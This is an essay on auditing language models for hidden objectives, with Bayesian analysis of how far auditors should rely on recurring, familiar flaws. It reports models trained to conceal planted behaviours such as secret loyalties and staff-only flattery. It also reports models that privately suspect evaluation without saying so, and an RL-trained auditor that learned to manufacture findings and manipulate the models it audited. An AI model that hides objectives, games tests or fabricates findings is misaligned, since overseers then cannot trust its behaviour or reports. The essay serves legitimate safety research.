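One planted behaviour resembles the secret preference for a supplier. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. The auditing agent succeeded by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included many of them, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff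 from different AI companies. With the lighter concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the chat-trained one. It did so without a catalogue of earlier faults, since the clue came from the audited model's own training.

Agents also failed when they had the right evidence. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Some agents read summaries of conversations that described this change directly, but they took it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Sycophancy is among the best-known faults of chat models, so the agents seem to have settled on a familiar explanation too early. But enthusiastic answers are often flattering, so the agents might have confused the two even if sycophancy were rare.

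### A standard list of scenarios

The AuditBench result most relevant to recurrence involves Petri, an open-source auditing tool that turns short written scenarios into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default scenarios on every model and kept the 50 conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read either summaries or full transcripts of these conversations. Many of the default scenarios give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, which reflects what the scenarios' designers thought might go wrong in an advanced model.

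| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's transcripts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 audits | 41 of 64 audits |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 audits | 37 of 64 audits |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The gain on the first behaviour and the loss on the second almost cancel out, so the overall fall of 4.6 points (about 41 of 896 audits) comes from the other 12 behaviours.

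The agent given the transcripts could still chat with the model as before, but it missed the animal behaviour in many audits, although ordinary questions had revealed it 94% of the time. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without transcripts almost never raised. This suggests that a fixed list of expected failures can distract an auditor from faults that open questioning would find.

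It doesn't prove that a recurrence prior has this effect. Petri's list contains scenarios, not mechanisms found in other networks. The transcripts record the audited model's own answers, so they are direct evidence about that model, but the list determined which evidence the agent saw. The agents may also have done worse only because they asked fewer questions. Fifty transcripts from a much broader set of scenarios might have distracted them just as much.

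A tool that produced no list also distracted the agents. It steered the audited model towards honesty, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads. Success fell to 22.3%, well below the result with Petri. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have used both tools better.

No published study appears to have varied how much an auditor relies on recurrence, though AuditBench already supplies the models and the agent needed to do so. To isolate the effect of recurrence, researchers could give every agent the same number of transcripts, but base some agents' scenarios on faults already found in other models and choose the other agents' scenarios without regard to past faults. They could also tell half the agents what earlier audits had found and compare the results for common and rare behaviours.

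### Auditors rewarded for finding faults

AuditBench does not measure the false alarms that come from searching too freely. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not count against an auditor whose tenth is right. In practice, a developer would soon stop trusting an auditor who reported ten faults when nine of them were imaginary.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models by rewarding it for good investigations. Under two early rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. One reward scored how concerning its findings were when it examined ordinary production models. The auditor trained on this score mostly pressured models into confessing or failed outright. The other reward marked only success or failure on models whose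 system prompts contained a hidden behaviour, and the auditor trained on it became aggressive and manipulative.

They then replaced the scores with comparisons, in which a judge chose the better of two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. Comparisons were harder to exploit, but the auditor still raised too many false alarms unless it also trained on models with no planted behaviour. In the best version, these clean models made up half of the training. That auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and it also did well on AuditBench's fine-tuned models, which it had not trained on. When the researchers sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy, they found that the auditor had come to rely on controlled experiments, changing the framing of a question and comparing the answers.

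False alarms matter because most audited models will probably not have any given serious flaw. Suppose one model in 50 has a secret loyalty and an auditor detects it 80% of the time. In 1,000 audits, the auditor will find 16 of the 20 models with a secret loyalty. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 980, it will raise 196 false alarms, and only 16 of its 212 reports, about 8%, will be correct. If it wrongly flags 1%, it will raise about ten false alarms, and 62% of its reports will be correct.

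An auditor therefore needs a fairly strong expectation that a model is clean until the evidence shows otherwise. A recurrence prior, by contrast, is an expectation about which flaw a model has if it has one. An auditor can demand strong evidence before raising any alarm without demanding more for an unfamiliar mechanism than for a familiar one. Practising on clean models encourages this general caution, but practising on planted behaviours could accidentally make auditors more sceptical of unfamiliar mechanisms if they learn what sorts of behaviour researchers like to plant.

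### Putting a model's activity into words

An auditor can try to read a model's internal activity directly instead of starting from a list of suspected behaviours. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes the kind of tool that Blasi Núñez and colleagues later used to recover secret words.

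A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the audited model. The verbaliser *V* receives the model's internal activity *h* at one position in a text and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor *R* reads only the description and tries to recover the activity. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

A description scores well if the activity can be rebuilt from it. The finished versions for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in that activity. The verbaliser is not given a target to look for, which is its main attraction for an auditor who does not know what is wrong.

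An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message could plausibly have suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data. Someone working from a list of common faults would have had little reason to suspect this one.

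Natural language autoencoders were also tested in full audits of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden objective. In pretraining, the model had read invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI answers, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Fine-tuning then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The sparse autoencoder produced features for single biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

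In these audits, agents that could search only the model's pretraining data did better than agents that could search all of its training data, which was an unplanned finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents had a strong prior that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so those that could search the fine-tuning data looked mostly there. The agents limited to pretraining data searched it for terms like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

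Of the audits considered here, this one comes closest to showing that a prior caused auditors to miss something. The prior was reasonable and partly right, since fine-tuning did teach the model to act on the biases. It led the agents to one real cause and away from the other. But the researchers inferred the prior from where the agents searched and did not vary it. The prior was also about which stage of training produces a flaw, which is only loosely related to whether a mechanism recurs across networks.

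Natural language autoencoders have serious failings of their own:

- They often make false claims about the text the model is reading, and more training did not reduce the rate. General themes are more reliable than details.
- The results depend on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the Haiku model mentioned reward-model bias, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not, although they mentioned individual biases.
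- A model may be unable to put some of its own activity into words. The trigger for a backdoor could be an example.
- Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so reading every position becomes impractical in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Two of the workarounds could hide rare mechanisms. Because the descriptions contain errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in a claim that appears at several nearby positions, and they show that such claims are more often true. But a trigger that activates at a single position might be described only once, and an auditor who followed the rule strictly would disregard it. Reading only a sample of positions to save money could also miss such a trigger. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, yet descriptions of 50 randomly chosen positions per answer often showed no sign of this.

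The tool's training also builds in expectations. Before the main training, both networks learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of what a language model might be thinking about as it reads a text. The researchers say this introduces unknown biases. If those summaries mostly cover familiar kinds of thought, the verbaliser may describe an unusual one in familiar terms.

### How developers divide the work

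OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately stress-tests a model's alignment. Monitoring and auditing can also find faults that nobody had listed.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote tests based on those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. These tests should help if the next model fails in the same way.

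Real conversations provide a broader sample, but audits that use them can also miss problems. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method has a new model continue the openings of past conversations. The company says that this gives a representative picture of problems above a certain frequency in current use, whereas traditional tests can target a very rare problem if someone has predicted it. Both approaches could therefore miss a rare problem that nobody predicted. Deployment Simulation also reuses automated graders written for known kinds of bad behaviour, which could fail to mark an unfamiliar fault even if it appeared in a simulated conversation.

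Another problem with fixed tests is that models can recognise them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model suspected a test, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing.

Outsiders are beginning to check whether the tests are adequate. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the AI research organisation Transluce describes a six-week project in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These are all well-known kinds of misbehaviour, so the project may reveal less about how the evaluations handle unfamiliar ones.

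Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses recurrence as one of several arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. This argument draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Others draw on experiments with deliberately harmful training, on how the company trained the current models, and on its direct assessment of them. Experience with earlier models provides little evidence about a flaw with a new cause. The report separately addresses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

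The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not audit the models themselves.

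## How to weigh recurrence against direct evidence

Arithmetic can settle some of the dispute over recurrence. Nobody has measured most of the relevant quantities in real audits, so the numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### What a count of networks can tell an auditor

Suppose researchers have studied 20 networks and found the same mechanism in all of them. Laplace's rule gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that the next network has it too, which is a good reason to look for it. But the figure isn't evidence about what else the next network contains, because it would be the same if all 20 networks also had a secret loyalty that nobody had looked for.

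For a mechanism found in none of the 20 networks, Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%, but the true share could be much higher. If a share *p* of all networks has the mechanism, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones all lack it is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. So by the usual 95% standard, a type of hidden objective that nobody found in 20 networks could still be present in about one in seven. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 networks without the mechanism, and methods that never miss it. If the methods catch it only half the time, the bound for 20 networks doubles to about 28%.

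These calculations apply only to a mechanism the auditor can already describe. To estimate the chance of finding one nobody has described, statisticians use the Good–Turing method, which relies on things seen exactly once. Suppose two of the 20 networks each have a mechanism found in none of the others. If researchers had studied the 20 in random order, the chance of finding a new mechanism in the last one would have been 2/20. If the next network is similar to these, the chance of finding a new mechanism in it is also about 10%.

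Software testers already use this estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats each new program behaviour as a newly discovered species and uses the estimate to measure the risk that remains after testing. The reciprocal of the estimate is the expected wait for the next discovery, about ten networks in this example. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), even if testing has exposed no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to deployed machine-learning systems and also counts situations that a system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

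With only 20 networks, the 10% is very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the simplest case, in which each of *N* independent draws shows one thing. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*N*).

For *N* = 20 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. Guaranteeing an error below ten percentage points would take about 2,600 draws. These bounds are cautious, so the actual error is probably smaller.

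The estimate also depends on how researchers searched the 20 networks. If they had checked only for catalogued mechanisms, they would have missed the two unusual ones, and the estimate would have been zero. Researchers who favour familiar mechanisms may therefore fail to collect the data that would show how many unusual ones they miss.

In an audit, the most doubtful assumption is that the next network comes from the same population as the others. A software tester can ensure this by drawing every test from the same generator. But if a company fine-tuned the model on its own customer chats, the assumption fails for anything the chats created. The 10% is then not an estimate of the chance that the chats created a new mechanism, and the 14% is not an upper bound on that chance. The networks must also be independent of one another, which OpenAI's three goblin-prone models were not.

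### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective peculiar to its own training. The audit wrongly flags 5% of models that have no such objective. Let *p* be the starting probability, *s* the audit's sensitivity (the share of such objectives it would catch) and *f* its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean result is

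*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If the audit would catch half of such objectives, a clean result lowers the probability from 1% to 0.53%. If the auditor concentrates on familiar mechanisms and would catch only a tenth of them, the probability falls only to 0.95%. The second audit therefore provides almost no evidence about this kind of flaw, however thoroughly the auditor checked for others.

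Sensitivity also affects what a positive result means. The last column below assumes that a second, independent test on the model is also positive, and that this test is 20 times as likely to be positive when the objective exists as when it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 20).

| Starting probability | Share of such objectives caught | After a clean audit | After a positive audit | After a positive second test as well |
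|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.53% | 9% | 67% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.95% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 1% | 17% |

The bottom row shows a sceptical auditor who considers the objective ten times less likely but searches just as well. After two positive results, this auditor puts the probability of the objective at only 17%, but a third positive result from an independent test of the same strength would raise it to 80%. Lost sensitivity is harder to make up for. Of 100 models with such an objective, the more sensitive audit flags 50 and the audit focused on familiar mechanisms flags ten. The focused audit gives the other 40 a clean result, so nobody has a reason to run the second test on them. A recurrence prior therefore does most of its harm by changing where auditors look, rather than by lowering their starting probability.

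The assumed sensitivity of 50% is plausible, since Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool led to success in 58% of audits. The 10% has no measured counterpart. It also covers only unfamiliar objectives, and a focused search should be better at finding familiar ones. Suppose it catches 80% of those, while an open search catches half of both kinds. If a share *q* of all hidden objectives is familiar, the focused search catches more overall when

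0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which means when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Much of the disagreement about recurrence is really about the value of *q*, which nobody knows. An auditor who expects most flaws to be familiar could reasonably focus on those, provided that the report doesn't present a clean result as evidence against the rest.

Weak tests are a realistic worry. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one case in 100 were bad, only about 1.6% of human auditors' flags would be correct at the accuracy they measured.

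An auditor with two tests has to decide how to combine them. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, compare ways of doing this in medical diagnosis. Suppose the audit catches 50% of hidden objectives with 5% false alarms, and the second test catches 80% with 4%, which gives the likelihood ratio of 20. If the auditor requires both to be positive, they catch 40% with 0.2% false alarms. If either one is enough, they catch 90%, but with 8.8% false alarms. It therefore makes sense to investigate when either test is positive and to report a hidden objective only when both are.

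All of this assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption and acknowledge that real test results may be correlated. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity could easily share a flaw. Comparing the model's answers to matched questions would be a better check on an autoencoder's finding, because it relies on different evidence.

### When a familiar explanation counts against another

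Finding one cause of a behaviour can make another cause less likely, which is called "explaining away". *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) gives the example of an unusually good crop, which could be due to fertiliser or good weather. Someone who learns that the weather was excellent has less reason to think the farmer used fertiliser.

The effect depends on how the causes combine. Suppose that *A* and *B* are independent causes of a behaviour *C*. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, prove that once *C* has occurred, finding *A* makes *B* less likely exactly when

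*P*(*C* | both) × *P*(*C* | neither) < *P*(*C* | only *A*) × *P*(*C* | only *B*).

The inequality holds when either cause can produce the behaviour alone. If the left side is larger, finding *A* makes *B* more likely, which can happen when the causes work together. For example, someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a spark.

Before testing the model that praises weak business plans, the auditor gives flattery a 30% chance and a secret preference for one supplier a 1% chance. The model would have a 5% chance of praising the test plans if it had neither trait, 90% if it had one and 99% if it had both. Seeing the praise raises the probability of the secret preference from 1% to 3%. Finding flattery then lowers it to 1.1%.

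The familiar explanation removes the suspicion that the praise created, but it cannot make a secret preference less probable than it was before the test, because a model with the preference is at least as likely to praise the plans as one without it. The auditor therefore has as much reason to look for a secret preference as before. A familiar explanation for the praise is also not evidence for or against an objective that would show up in some other behaviour.

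Finding flattery could even increase the suspicion of a secret preference, because fine-tuning might have built the preference out of the model's existing tendency to flatter, so that the two work together. Druzdzel and Henrion add that an unchecked third cause can also lead one cause to raise the probability of another. In their example, averaged over the third cause, the effect has a probability of 0.99 with both of the other causes, 0.5 with either one and 0.3 with neither. Since 0.99 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5, finding one cause when the effect is present makes the other more likely. If it were known whether the third cause was present, finding one would make the other less likely. An auditor who has not checked the system prompt, for instance, may not know whether flattery counts for or against a secret preference.

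It is safer for the auditor to remove the familiar mechanism and measure how much of the behaviour remains, and in which cases, than to guess how much the mechanism explains. Suppose the model praises 600 of 1,000 weak plans, and 100 of the 1,000 use the supplier. With the flattery feature switched off, it praises 117. The auditor could correctly report that flattery accounts for about 80% of the praise. But if 90 of the remaining 117 plans use the supplier, this overall figure hides the fact that the model still praises 90% of the plans that use the supplier and only 3% of the others.

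### Reading what remains

Behaviour that remains after a mechanism is removed does not always come from a separate mechanism. When Haseeb and Tahir reverted the top five heads in their medical model, it kept 59% of its misaligned rate, and part of that could come from how the rest of the network responded to the change.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small compensates when heads are switched off, using sentences in which the model has to name Mary instead of John. Three heads normally help write the correct name. Switching them off changes the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for their loss. An auditor who saw only this change might underestimate the three heads, concluding that they account for about a tenth of the ability. Switching off all 11 heads together does 1.9 times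 as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head twice and compute

(effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present).

In GPT-2, this score ranked a documented backup head above another head in 94% of pairings, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed first instead, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general. The auditor has to name the main mechanism before using this score, so familiar mechanisms are a natural starting point.

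Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account, in which many of the components that seem to step in were active all along. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. Instead of simply switching off a main component, they varied its signal by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component *r* roughly followed a straight line,

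*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ.

If γᵣ is negative, the component opposes the main signal even in the normal network. When a researcher weakens the signal, the component opposes it less, which looks like repair. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The relationship was linear only for doses between −1 and 1.

A single ablation can make the removed mechanism look less important than it is, and what remains look more independent, whether the compensating components were dormant or already active. An auditor can vary the strength of the ablation and measure the other components again afterwards. The auditor can also check where the remaining behaviour occurs. If backups for flattery produced the remaining praise, it should be spread across all the plans, so praise concentrated on one supplier suggests another cause.

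### How much search a small probability justifies

Suppose another search costs *C*. If the objective exists, the search finds it with probability *s* and avoids a loss of *B*. If it doesn't exist, the search raises a false alarm with probability *f*, which costs *L* to investigate. The search is worth its cost when

*psB* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*fL*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*C* + *fL*) / (*sB* + *fL*).

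Böttcher and Felder derive the same threshold for medical tests, following work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980. They also derive an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat the patient without testing. An auditor's equivalent of treatment might be to recommend delaying a release while the developer retrains the model.

Suppose each search carries a loss of 1, a false alarm 20 and a missed objective 1,000, and false alarms occur in 5% of searches. An open search that catches half of unfamiliar objectives is then worthwhile if the probability of such an objective is above 2/501, or 0.4%. For a focused search that catches a tenth of them, the threshold is 2/101, or about 2%. So if the auditor starts with a probability of 1%, the open search is worthwhile for finding unfamiliar objectives and the focused one is not. If the open search finds nothing, the probability falls to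 0.53%, which still justifies a second open search if its mistakes would be independent of the first's. If the second also finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.28%, and the auditor should stop.

The probability threshold for the open search depends heavily on *B*. If the loss were 100 units instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise from about 0.4% to about 4%. A much larger loss, such as one from a secret loyalty in a widely used model, could lower it far below 0.4%. The search has no value if the developer would release the model regardless of the results.

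Auditors can still run familiar checks first, because these often cost little. Leaving false alarms aside, an auditor can rank checks by *psB*/*C*, the expected loss avoided per unit of cost. Suppose flattery has a 30% probability, a check for it catches 80% of cases and costs 0.1, and finding it avoids a loss of 10. That check scores 24, while the open search for a secret preference scores 5, so the auditor should check for flattery first. But the open search avoids more expected loss in total (5 units against 2.4), so the flattery check should not replace it.

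*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained small networks to detect lies told by four language models, varying how much of each model's internals a detector could read, how many queries it learned from and how large it was. Access to one hidden layer helped a lot, and further layers added little. For kinds of lie that a detector had not learned from, more access did not always help, but larger detectors continued to do better. An auditor who can't get deeper access might therefore improve a search for unfamiliar faults by using more computation. However, these detectors had at most 30,000 weights, and they had to classify individual replies, which is easier than discovering an objective.

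### The recipe or the run

Once an auditor has found a flaw, recurrence can help the developer decide what to fix. If the flaw returns whenever the developer repeats the training with a new seed, the cause is in the data, the reward or the starting model. If it appears in only one run, training again may be enough to remove it.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs differed only in their seed. Two had average scores near 76, while the third scored 68.7 and was worse at both logic and instruction-following. All three wrote their reasoning in Greek, as the training intended. The training recipe therefore produced the Greek reasoning, but the low score was specific to one run, which a developer could discard.

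Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with only one. For one of those three, a Llama model, the alignment score fell by 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, but only the larger fall was statistically significant. This looks more like a tendency that varies in strength between runs than a flaw present in only one of them.

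The seed also affected one of the remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while preserving most of the coding skill. In one Qwen model, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have stopped the second too late.

A few clean training runs are not enough to rule out the recipe as the source of a flaw. If the flaw does not return in three new runs, the recipe could still produce it up to 63% of the time, according to the zero-count bound. Ten clean runs lower that bound to 26%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. A developer who cannot do that many runs should audit the replacement model too.

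If the flaw does return, the developer still has to find which part of the training recipe causes it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the possible sources of 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers when the same facts are worded differently. They fine-tuned two pretrained models with three seeds each, then swapped the models' fine-tuning datasets. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the seed had a smaller effect. Replacing the fine-tuning data would therefore probably leave much of such a bias. A secret preference learned from customer chats should instead reappear when the developer fine-tunes another pretrained model on the same chats, though nobody appears to have tested this.

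These experiments require the original data and training code, which outside auditors often lack, and a test that can detect the flaw in each new copy. Recurrence across seeds can therefore guide the repair of a hidden objective only after someone has found it.

### An order of work

The following order of work follows from these arguments. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **List what was unusual about the model's training**, including private data and new rewards, and note which comparison models shared it.
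2. **Set aside part of the budget for an open search** before seeing any results. The cost threshold can help decide how much, and an early match with a familiar mechanism should not reduce it.
3. **Run the cheap checks for familiar mechanisms.** Confirm each match by intervening on the model, with random interventions as controls.
4. **Remove the confirmed mechanisms and measure again.** Look for backups, and break down the remaining behaviour by topic, user and wording.
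5. **Carry out the open search** without using the catalogue to choose where to look. If the original model is available, compare it with the fine-tuned one.
6. **Test any finding with a method that could not share the first method's mistakes.** Require the same strength of evidence for familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms.
7. **Repeat the training with new seeds** if the developer can provide the recipe, and use the result to choose a repair.
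8. **Report what the audit could have missed.** The auditor can estimate this by having colleagues plant unfamiliar objectives in copies of the model and counting how many the same procedure finds. Planted objectives may be easier to find than real ones, so the true sensitivity could be lower.
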